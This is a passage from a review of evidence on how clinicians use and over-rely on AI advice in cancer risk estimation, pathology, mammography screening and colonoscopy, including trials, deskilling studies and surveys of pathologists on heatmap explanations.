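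The doctors' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and the doctors then moved their estimates 10.2 points towards it. The average weight of advice was 0.54, higher than in most earlier research on advice, where people usually favour their own judgement. Doctors ignored the advice in 29% of cases and adopted it completely in 27%, while their final answer fell near the midpoint between their first estimate and the calculator's in only 12%. Doctors who gave a narrower range around their first estimate, a sign of confidence, moved less.

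Information about the algorithm had no detectable effect. Doctors who received it revised their estimates by 0.37 points more than the others, with a confidence interval from −1.17 to 1.90. A small effect remains possible, because the evidence for no effect barely met the researchers' own standard and a simpler analysis gave weak evidence of a 1.4-point difference. Meyer and colleagues had found much the same when they gave pathologists an equally general description of a Gleason grading tool.

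*Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), a second paper on the same doctors, examined whether changes in their risk estimates affected referrals. The doctors rated how likely they were to refer each patient urgently on a five-point scale. They changed their rating in 26% of cases but switched between referring and not referring in only 3%. Estimates can change a great deal without affecting the decision because English guidance uses a 3% risk threshold, so a doctor who lowers an estimate from 20% to 8% still has good reason to refer.

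Doctors were also more likely to change their inclination to refer when the calculator showed that they had underestimated the risk. The odds of a change were about three times as high as when they had overestimated it, which they had done in 70% of cases. One doctor wrote that a low score "doesn't really influence if I change my answers but a high likelihood does". This caution limits missed cancers but makes the calculator less useful for avoiding unnecessary referrals.

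The share of referral decisions that the researchers classed as appropriate rose from 63% to 68%. This is partly circular, because they defined an appropriate decision by whether QCancer put the invented patient's risk above or below 3%. A doctor who copied a mistaken score would have counted as improving. The experiment is therefore good evidence that doctors use the advice, but weaker evidence that patients would benefit. Doctors who received information about the algorithm rated it more favourably afterwards, but their referrals were no different. A hospital that judged an explanation by how much doctors liked it could easily overestimate its value.

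The stated source of advice can also change how much weight people give it. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, asked 283 palliative care professionals to estimate whether patients would survive for two weeks. All received identical advice, but the researchers told one randomly chosen group that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a clinician of a different profession. The average weight of advice was 0.44 for the supposed algorithm and 0.31 for the supposed colleague, even though the researchers described the algorithm as about as accurate as a doctor or nurse.

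### Treatment plans before and after a slide test

Decision-impact studies are closer to clinical practice because they involve real patients awaiting treatment. Doctors record a treatment plan before and after receiving the test result. The design is well established for tests of gene activity in tumours. In *Impact of the 21-Gene Assay in Patients with High-Clinical Risk*, such a test reduced recommendations for chemotherapy by 67% among women with breast cancer whose standard features had made them candidates for it.

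The Australian ASTuTE trial applies the same design to ArteraAI, the prostate test that combines biopsy slides with clinical data. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports interim results for the first 200 of a planned 800 men. All had intermediate-risk cancer and were due for radiotherapy. They and their doctors had to decide whether to add a short course of hormone therapy, which can make radiotherapy more effective but has unpleasant side effects.

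The doctor and patient first discussed treatment, recorded their preferences separately and then agreed on a decision. They repeated these steps after reading the test report, which shows the ten-year risk of distant spread and whether hormone therapy is likely to bring more or less benefit.

| Joint decision before the test | Number of men | Hormone therapy after the test | No hormone therapy after the test |
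|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone therapy | 74 | 22 | 52 |
| No hormone therapy | 126 | 3 | 123 |

The decision changed for 55 men (27.5%), and planned use of hormone therapy fell from 37% to 12.5%. Before the test, doctors favoured hormone therapy for 92 men, but only 59 men wanted it. After the test, doctors favoured it for 30 men and 24 wanted it.

Final decisions agreed with the test's prediction of benefit in 85.5% of cases. This is weak evidence that decisions followed each man's result, because the test predicted less benefit for 170 of the 200 men, and giving hormone therapy to no one would have produced 85% agreement. Of the 30 men for whom the test predicted more benefit, 17 decided against the treatment. Their median ten-year risk of distant spread was 2.5%, compared with 5.1% among the 13 who chose it.

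Those refusals are easy to defend. In the trial that Spratt and colleagues analysed, hormone therapy cut such men's risk of distant spread by about two-thirds. If it does the same here, treating 100 men with a 2.5% ten-year risk would prevent fewer than two cases. But the decision depends heavily on a risk estimate that nobody can check against the slide.

Wegener and colleagues acknowledge that the change may have other explanations. The trial had no comparison group, so some men might have changed their minds after a second consultation even without the test. Doctors who knew they were in a trial of the test may have been more willing to follow it. GenesisCare, which employs many of the authors, funded the trial and ran it with the test's maker, which employs two of the authors.

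A comparison group matters because before-and-after studies can get even the direction of an effect wrong. HCN's *Impact of genomic classifiers on risk stratification and treatment intensity* summarises a systematic review of gene tests in localised prostate cancer. In the observational studies, the tests made little difference or slightly increased the use of active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer instead of treating it at once. In the only randomised trial, fewer men chose surveillance after testing.

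More studies of how prognostic AI tests affect doctors' decisions are under way. In the United States, the DIRECT-AI registry has enrolled its first patient and will record treatment choices, doctors' confidence and longer-term outcomes after the ArteraAI test, according to Urology Times (2026). In England, NHS researchers are recording chemotherapy plans before and after the result of the OncoProg test, according to *Biomarker boost for clinical decision making* in The Pathologist.

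### Why a changed plan is not yet a better outcome

A wrong test result can change a treatment plan just as a correct one can. In ASTuTE, 52 men gave up hormone therapy after the test. If the test was right that they had little to gain, they avoided the side effects and lost almost no benefit. If it was wrong about all 52, and treatment would have cut a 2.6% ten-year risk of distant spread by two-thirds in each man, giving it up would lead to about one extra case over ten years.

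The decision figures would be identical either way, and a single extra case in ten years could easily be mistaken for chance. To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers would need to follow many more men for a long time and compare them with men whose doctors did not see the result. ASTuTE will report quality of life and cancer outcomes later, but without such a comparison group it will be hard to attribute them to the test.

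*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* cites a six-level scale for ranking evidence on AI in pathology, in which changed patient management is level four and patient outcomes are level five. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) describes a Danish study that measured outcomes after bowel cancer surgery. A model sorted 194 patients by their risk of dying within a year, and each risk group received a matching package of care around the operation. Severe complications affected 19.1% of these patients, compared with 28.0% under standard care. The study was not randomised, and the packages might have helped without the model.

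### The explanation remains untested

No experiment has yet compared doctors who see only a slide-based prediction of survival risk with doctors who also see why the model made it. The same gap exists for models that do not use slides. Nikitaras and colleagues discuss a tool that predicts the return of bowel cancer after surgery and shows which clinical variables contributed to the prediction. One hospital put the tool on its internal network and trained staff to use it, but nobody has prospectively tested whether the explanations improve decisions or outcomes.

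The tumour-adipose feature would be a good starting point for such an experiment, because pathologists can find it on the slide without the model. One group of doctors could see a bowel cancer patient's risk score alone, a second could also see a heatmap, and a third could read that the score was high because of widespread tumour beside fat. A pathologist in the third group could then check the slide for that feature.

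Measuring how doctors respond to wrong advice would require more care here than in a grading experiment, because a single patient's outcome cannot show that a predicted risk was wrong. The researchers could raise or lower some of the scores by a known amount and leave the explanations unchanged. But the explanations would then not match the scores, as in the Milan mammography study, whereas they might still match when the model itself makes an error. A more realistic test would use patients from a hospital where the model is known to overestimate risk, and compare how far each group's estimates differ from the survival rates recorded there.

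## Studies of AI in routine cancer diagnosis and screening

In an experiment, researchers know in advance which AI advice is wrong, so they can count how often doctors follow it. A hospital that uses AI on new patients doesn't know this. Studies of routine use can measure how many diagnoses change, how long patients wait and, with long enough follow-up, how many cancers doctors missed, but they are much less able to show whether a doctor missed a cancer because of the AI.

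### Articulate Pro

The Articulate Pro study tested AI on prostate biopsies at three specialist hospitals in England over about two years. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, published in May 2026, covers 1,613 cases. Pathologists used AI to report 1,049 of them. The software, Paige Prostate, labels each slide as suspicious or not suspicious. On a suspicious slide, it places a crosshair on the spot with the strongest evidence of cancer. It can fade out benign tissue and show where it detects each Gleason pattern.

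The pathologists first reported 564 cases without AI as a baseline, then tried the software in a small pilot. In the second-read phase, they examined each case alone, ordered any extra tests they wanted and locked their diagnosis before opening the AI output. In the concurrent-read phase, which had 604 cases, they could look at the output at any time. Only two hospitals completed the second-read phase, with 386 cases between them. The third stopped after 11 cases because the extra data entry and checks took too long.

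During the second-read phase, pathologists had to check a case further if they disagreed with the AI on whether it was benign or on its Grade Group. Disagreements between groups 4 and 5, which rarely affect immediate treatment, were exempt. The pathologist could order a special stain or ask a colleague, who could see both opinions. Pathologists checked 142 cases under this rule and another 16 by choice.

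These 158 checks changed the diagnosis or grade in 21 of the 386 cases (5.4%). Nineteen cases changed grade, and the other two were no longer diagnosed as benign. Panels of pathologists and cancer doctors judged that five of the changes (1.3% of cases) could have affected the patient's care. For example, one man became eligible for active surveillance but chose radical treatment.

The AI's main contribution may have been to prompt a second opinion, since the final grade differed from the AI's in ten of the 19 grade changes. In two of those ten, the AI had proposed a higher grade than the pathologist's, and the final grade was lower than both. Pathologists often disagree about grade, so second opinions on randomly chosen cases would also have changed some grades, but the study did not include that comparison. The researchers also had no independent way to confirm that the 21 new diagnoses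 were better than the old ones, so if the AI had led a pathologist to replace a correct grade with a wrong one, they would have counted that as a useful change.

One of the five important changes shows that expecting an AI check can change a pathologist's first reading. A pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain to make sure. Because the pathologist expected the AI to flag the area, they recorded the case as benign instead. The AI did flag it, and further testing led to a diagnosis of Grade Group 1 cancer. The study counts this as a diagnosis changed by AI, but according to the paper, the pathologist would have ordered the stain if no AI check had been planned. If the AI had missed the area, the benign diagnosis might have stood.

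Other pathologists may have reacted in the opposite way. At one hospital, they diagnosed atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), a small area that looks suspicious but is not conclusively cancer, in 9.2% of second-read cases, compared with about 6% at baseline and 3.9% in the concurrent-read phase. The researchers suggest that chance may explain the difference, or that pathologists examined cases more anxiously when they knew the AI might expose a mistake. Either reaction would make the locked diagnosis slightly different from the one a pathologist would have made without AI.

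An earlier reader study of the same software found a larger benefit than Articulate Pro did. The review *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* reports that AI raised the sensitivity of 18 pathologists in the earlier study from 88.7% to 96.6% on 610 biopsies. In Articulate Pro, AI changed the diagnosis from benign in only two of 386 cases. The English pathologists in Articulate Pro were all specialists, and they diagnosed whole cases with stains and colleagues available, so the AI had fewer mistakes to catch. General pathologists might benefit more.

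### Faster reports and fewer stains

The researchers compared the concurrent-read phase with the baseline to measure the effect on the laboratory's work. The extra stains in the table are immunohistochemical stains, which use antibodies to mark particular proteins and help pathologists decide whether a doubtful gland is cancerous.

| Hospital | Cases with extra stains, before AI | Cases with extra stains, with AI | Mean turnaround, before AI | Mean turnaround, with AI |
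|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.9% | 24.1% | 163 hours | 131 hours |
| B | 25.7% | 14.0% | 134 hours | 140 hours |
| C | 40.0% | 20.7% | 303 hours | 274 hours |

Staining fell by a statistically significant amount at all three hospitals after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. Turnaround time fell significantly only at hospital A, by 30.1 hours after adjustment. That hospital had built the AI into its laboratory system. At hospital B, a second pathologist routinely reports every case in time for the treatment meeting, so faster reading would not necessarily produce an earlier report.

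These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things may have changed in the meantime. At hospital C, only two of the four pathologists in the concurrent-read phase had also taken part in the baseline phase.

The fall in staining also has two possible explanations. The researchers attribute it to greater certainty, which would make it a saving if the certainty was justified. But pathologists who relied too much on the AI would also order fewer stains, which are one of the main ways to check a doubtful diagnosis. The proportions of benign and malignant diagnoses did not change significantly between the phases, so a large number of missed cancers is unlikely, although a handful would not have shown up in that comparison.

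Eight of the 11 pathologists answered a survey at the end of the study. All eight felt confident using the AI and wanted to keep it, and seven wanted to use it for every case. Only one thought it might reduce requests for stains, although requests had fallen sharply at every hospital.

The eight pathologists considered the AI most useful for supporting a benign diagnosis when it flagged nothing, and all agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas. In the second-read phase, the AI flagged nothing in 54 cases, but 11 of these were abnormal, including nine with atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) and two with cancer. In the concurrent-read phase, six of 120 unflagged cases were abnormal, all of them ASAP. The developers had not trained the software to recognise ASAP as a separate category, and pathologists disagree about it too. Still, the eight pathologists were somewhat more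 confident in unflagged cases than the second-read results justify.

Opinions on grading were more divided. Six of the eight said the AI's grades matched theirs in most cases, but measured agreement in the second-read phase was moderate at one hospital (kappa 0.51) and lower at the other (0.38). Three worried that the AI might influence their grading, three did not, and two were neutral.

### How over-reliance can make an AI look better

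Articulate Pro measured the AI's accuracy against the final report, which the pathologist signed after seeing the AI output. If the AI and the pathologist both missed a cancer, the study counted the AI's benign result as correct. The invented figures below show how this affects the AI's measured sensitivity. In both columns, 400 patients have cancer and the AI flags 388 of them, so its true sensitivity is 97.0%.

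| | Pathologists who check for themselves | Pathologists who over-rely on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI flags | 388 | 388 |
| Cancers the AI misses but the pathologist finds | 9 | 1 |
| Cancers that nobody records | 3 | 11 |
| Measured sensitivity of the AI | 97.7% | 99.7% |

The second group misses eight more cancers, yet its hospital would report higher accuracy for the AI. Follow-up might eventually reveal those cancers, but many prostate cancers grow slowly, and Articulate Pro did not assess long-term outcomes.

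Between the second-read and concurrent-read phases, the AI's measured sensitivity rose from 96.7% to 99.3% at hospital A and from 96.4% to 100% at hospital B, and its specificity also rose. Over-reliance on the AI would produce such increases, but they are weak evidence of it because the second-read phase included more ASAP at hospital A and only 65 benign cases in total. Articulate Pro still cannot rule out over-reliance, because the concurrent-read phase recorded no unaided diagnosis and did not require anyone to check cases on which the pathologist and the AI agreed.

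Paige, which makes the software, employed some of the authors and helped design the study and write the paper. It took no part in the analysis, and the paper reports several results unfavorable to the software. A study independent of Paige would still have had the problem with the reference diagnosis.

### The CONFIDENT trials in Utrecht

Two smaller Dutch trials could find cancers that both the pathologist and the AI had missed. If the pathologist found no cancer on the routine slide, the laboratory applied an extra stain that makes tumour cells stand out. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, which describes the plans for both trials, notes that this kind of reference standard exists for detecting tumours but not for grading them.

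*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports CONFIDENT-B, which tested an AI product from Visiopharm on sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to which a breast cancer is likely to spread. *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025) reports CONFIDENT-P, which tested the detection part of Paige Prostate. In both studies, University Medical Center Utrecht allocated patients biweekly, not individually at random, to reading with AI or ordinary reading.

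| | CONFIDENT-B | CONFIDENT-P |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 190 specimens | 82 patients |
| Extra stains without AI | If the routine slides showed no cancer | As part of the standard reading |
| Extra stains with AI | If the routine slides showed no cancer | If the slide showed no cancer or the pathologist wanted them |
| Relative risk of needing stains per cancer detected | 0.68, adjusted | 0.55 |
| Reading time with AI | 3 min 41 s, against 6 min 4 s | 139 s per slide, against 112 s (not significant) |

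The larger saving in CONFIDENT-P may be due as much to the staining policy as to the AI. The control group received stains as standard, while pathologists with AI could wait and see whether they needed them. Pathologists without AI would also have saved stains if they had been allowed to wait. Before AI, the English pathologists in Articulate Pro ordered stains in only 26% to 40% of cases. In CONFIDENT-P, pathologists reported high confidence more often with AI (80%) than without it (56%), but confidence does not guarantee accuracy. An earlier conference abstract by Flach, Stathonikos and colleagues, *The CONFIDENT-P trial*, lists research funding from Paige.

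CONFIDENT-B made a fairer comparison because both groups followed the same staining rule. Pathologists needed stains to find 40% of metastases with AI and 44% without it. The metastases in the AI group were smaller and harder to see, and the difference became significant only after adjustment for their size. The time saving is based on only 27 measurements of two pathologists.

The staining revealed tumour cells that both the AI and the pathologist had missed. In the AI group, 11 specimens contained only isolated tumour cells, in clusters no wider than 0.2 mm. The AI missed these cells in six specimens and the pathologist missed them in eight, so both must have missed them in at least three. Both also missed one larger deposit, a micrometastasis, in tissue damaged by heat during surgery. A study like Articulate Pro would have counted the cases that both missed as correct negative results.

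Nothing suggests that the AI caused these misses or made pathologists less careful. Pathologists without AI missed isolated tumour cells in all seven specimens that contained them, and they found seven of 14 micrometastases, whereas the AI group found eight of ten. These numbers are too small to show how much the AI improved detection.

The AI-assisted pathologists missed one other micrometastasis even though the AI had outlined it in yellow and orange, its colours for low and intermediate suspicion. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues could not say why the pathologist had overlooked it. Each slide had about seven yellow outlines on average, and false alarms were mostly yellow or orange. A pathologist who has dismissed many harmless yellow outlines may well dismiss one that marks a metastasis.

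### Breast screening and the cancers found later

Breast screening programmes can follow the women they screen to find cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, with the AI's marks to help them.

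The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The number of cancers found at screening comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
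| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in the trial, which mainly aimed to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio of the rates between the groups was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met this aim. The result is compatible with either a useful reduction in interval cancers or a modest increase.

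The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but it does not mean that the AI prevented a similar share of later cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2, which matches few of the extra cancers. Some of the rest would probably have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have caused harm. The position paper argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

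MASAI is strong evidence that this combination of AI and radiologists is safe overall. It is much weaker evidence about over-reliance, because its totals combine cancers that the AI helped radiologists find with any that it led them to miss. If a radiologist relaxed after seeing a low score and overlooked a visible tumour, the AI group would have one more interval cancer, but better detection in another woman could offset it.

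An interval cancer does not by itself mean that anyone made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82. To find misses caused by AI, a screening programme would have to review the cancers that were visible on earlier mammograms, check what the AI had shown at the time and estimate whether the radiologist would have spotted them without it.

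AI often fails to give a strong warning about interval cancers. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer of two versions gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening but only 44.5% of interval cancers. The update improved the first figure but barely changed the second. Under MASAI's rules, only one reader examines a mammogram without the highest score, so fewer people can notice the AI's mistake.

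Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, hid the AI's results from the radiologists during the first reading so that the AI could not influence them. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Hiding the AI's results keeps radiologists from over-relying on them, but also from using the AI's marks to find small tumours.

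A Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot let AI clear low-risk mammograms with no human reading. Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. The abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer reports that workload fell by 63.6% and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. Recalls for further tests also rose by 14.8%, too much to meet the study's standard for non-inferiority. Radiologists cannot over-rely on AI for mammograms they never read, but a cancer that the AI clears will stay hidden until it causes symptoms or appears at a later screen.

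MASAI's large gain in detection is not typical. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screens and found almost the same detection rate with AI as with two readers (risk ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Some of the studies were retrospective, which makes them weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but a hospital that uses different software or divides the work differently should still not expect MASAI's results.

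### Colonoscopy after regular use of AI

Long-term use of AI might also change how well doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived.

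Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres. But the doctors still found about six advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies, so the extra growths they missed seem to have been mainly less serious.

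Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, randomised trials that compare days with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because using AI has already made the doctors worse at working without it.

There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that fatigue or haste alone could have caused doctors to find fewer growths. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which might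 have shown whether this happened. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

The mix of patients may also have changed. The researchers could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, because it was unknown in more than a third of cases. Some of the fall in detection rates could also be due to chance, since the two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to be lower when measured again.

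Results from the days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, more than the 22.4% without AI but less than the original 28.4%. Randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, so it should have lifted the rate above the original level if the patients and working conditions had stayed the same. Either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or something else lowered detection on days with and without AI.

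In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that behaviour changed but call it "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to remove. That would be reasonable while the AI is on, but it does not help patients examined without it. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

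A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
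|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's performance differed significantly before and after using AI, once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the AI but showed no clear lasting improvement. Their months of practice during the trial could have hidden a small loss of skill, and some performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

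Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed the kind of loss that may have occurred in Poland.

Neither study involved pathologists. A laboratory would resemble the Polish centres more than the Norwegian ones if it used AI for only some cases, for example because the software reads prostate biopsies but not bladder biopsies, or because it fails for a day. The laboratory could compare its pathologists' accuracy on unaided cases before and after adopting AI, as long as it also recorded how many cases each pathologist had to read.

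### Whether doctors looked at the explanations

Studies of routine use have collected little information about how doctors use explanations. In their laboratory experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi's group logged each time a radiologist opened a heatmap or chart. In the concurrent-read phase of Articulate Pro, pathologists could open the crosshair and the Gleason overlay whenever they wanted, but the paper does not report how often they did. The researchers also interviewed and observed pathologists at one hospital and plan to publish those results separately.

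van Dooijeweert and colleagues report that four of the five pathologists in CONFIDENT-B used the AI during the trial. They do not report whether a pathologist looked at the outlines on a particular slide, so they cannot tell whether the missed yellow outline was seen and dismissed or never seen at all. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, two doctors said they kept the AI on throughout the examination, while the others switched it on only as they withdrew the camera. The AI marked polyps with a box and a sound, and some doctors found the sound disturbing.

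In MASAI, radiologists in the AI group received the AI's marks on mammograms together with a new system for deciding how many people read each one. The trial therefore can't show whether the marks account for much of the extra detection or none of it. Another trial could test this by giving some radiologists both the score and the marks, and others only the score.

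## What doctors say about explanations in surveys and interviews

Software logs can record that a doctor opened a heatmap but not what the doctor thought of it, so researchers usually show doctors some explanations, collect ratings and sometimes hold interviews. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 studies of clinical decision tools, 16 of which used questionnaires. The median study had about 16 participants. Attitudes were mainly positive in 20 studies and neutral in the other 11.

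### The explainability paradox

The best-known study of this kind in pathology, *The Explainability Paradox* (Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues, 2022), combined an online questionnaire with expert interviews. According to *Explainable AI*, lecture slides from Masaryk University, 25 people answered the questionnaire: 12 consultants, six researchers, four pathologists in training and three technicians.

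The example task was measuring Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. The laboratory stains the tissue for it, and the percentage of tumour nuclei that take up the stain indicates how fast the tumour is growing. Software can do the counting by classifying each nucleus as positive or negative. The study's code repository, Evans's *xai-in-digital-pathology*, describes the seven explanations that respondents saw, which were of five kinds:

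- two heatmaps, one for a single cell and one for a whole region
- a ranking of the features that counted most towards a positive result (concept attribution)
- typical positive and negative cells from the region (prototypes)
- two sets of generated cells that changed gradually, with the model's answer for each (counterfactuals)
- a display of the cells about which the model was least certain (trust scores)

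Respondents rated how intelligible, informative and valuable each explanation was. Apart from a Grad-CAM heatmap, the explanations were mostly illustrations. The team mocked up the changing cells with morphing software and made the other graphics in an image editor. Illustrations are reasonable for a study of first impressions, but respondents could not tell from them whether an explanation misrepresented a model.

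In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), pathologists preferred simple visual explanations that resembled their own way of diagnosing, but they worried that such explanations could be interpreted in several ways. For example, a heatmap that highlights a brown-stained nucleus suggests that the software responded to the stain, but it would look much the same if the software had responded to the nucleus's size or outline. Ruling out the wrong interpretation takes more detail, which busy pathologists may not want.

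*Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, including Evans, 2023) cites the study when it warns that ambiguous explanations can encourage positive confirmation bias. A pathologist who expects the model to look at the right cells sees those cells highlighted and concludes that the model reasons correctly. Heatmap techniques also often produce different maps of the same image, and most doctors do not know which technique was used or where it fails.

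Like the neurosurgeons in Jin's study, pathologists who tried the system described in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) found some heatmaps confusing because they did not explain what the software had detected. Plass and colleagues recommend interactive displays that let pathologists ask what would happen if a feature were different.

Evans and colleagues did not measure whether any of the explanations changed a diagnosis. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) points out that they also did not measure trust in practice or reliance on the advice.

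### Five heatmaps for Gleason grading

Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, asked all 15 pathologists at the University Hospital of Augsburg to judge five kinds of heatmap for a working Gleason grading model. Grad-CAM and GradCAM++ colour broad areas, while the other three (integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a basic saliency map) pick out fine, scattered detail. Each pathologist assessed one to five slides, giving 44 evaluations in total.

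GradCAM++ ranked first in 66% of the evaluations, and Grad-CAM most often ranked second. On a five-point scale, GradCAM++ averaged 3.95 for marking the regions of interest, compared with 3.30 for the saliency map. It averaged 3.89 for being transparent and understandable, compared with 3.14 for guided backpropagation.

The question about regions of interest measures plausibility, and the Augsburg study did not test faithfulness. The two can differ, as they did in Costa da Silva's tests. Integrated gradients did fairly well in Jamshidi Idaji's deletion tests but drew five negative comments and no positive ones in Augsburg. The deletion tests used different models from the Augsburg study, so the method may have been less faithful in Augsburg, but the pathologists could not have known whether it was.

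A software mistake made this problem more obvious. Each method had a general overlay and another that showed the Gleason patterns separately. Grad-CAM's general overlay was inverted, so it highlighted the wrong regions, but Grad-CAM still came second overall. Manz and colleagues take this as a sign that pathologists like maps with broad areas. It may also mean that pathologists can rate a map highly when part of its display is wrong. However, they preferred Grad-CAM's other overlay, which was correct, in 33 of 44 evaluations, and may have based their ranking on it.

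In 29 of the 44 evaluations, the pathologists agreed that the explanations were helpful, and in 27 they agreed that the explanations made the AI more trustworthy. Manz and colleagues conclude that explanations can improve acceptance. However, no group used the AI without explanations, so the study recorded the pathologists' opinions but did not measure the explanations' effect. The researchers had also chosen ten slides that the AI graded accurately, so greater trust was always appropriate, and the study did not test whether the heatmaps would help a pathologist notice a wrong grade.

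Developers still use preference tests to support new methods. In *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025), eight pathologists ranked three unlabelled heatmaps for 25 cases by biological relevance. Senior pathologists ranked the developers' own method first in 86% of evaluations, and junior pathologists did so in 97%. Hiding the method names made the comparison fair, but it tested only how plausible the heatmaps looked. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends that researchers measure a heatmap's faithfulness and its consistency across hospitals instead of asking whether it looks reasonable.

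### Fifty-one studies and six outcomes

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of imaging AI. Most of the studies concerned X-rays or MRI, and only a few concerned pathology. The reviewers sorted the results into six outcomes. The table counts only studies that used a dedicated measure, such as a rating scale or an accuracy test.

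| Outcome | Question | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can clinicians make sense of the explanation? | 33 | 25 (76%) | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | Are they more willing to depend on the model? | 33 | 24 (73%) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision-making | Does diagnostic performance change? | 34 | 23 (68%) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Actionability | Is the explanation useful for clinical decisions? | 22 | 20 (91%) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
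| Preference | Do clinicians favour one method? | 18 | 14 (78%) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
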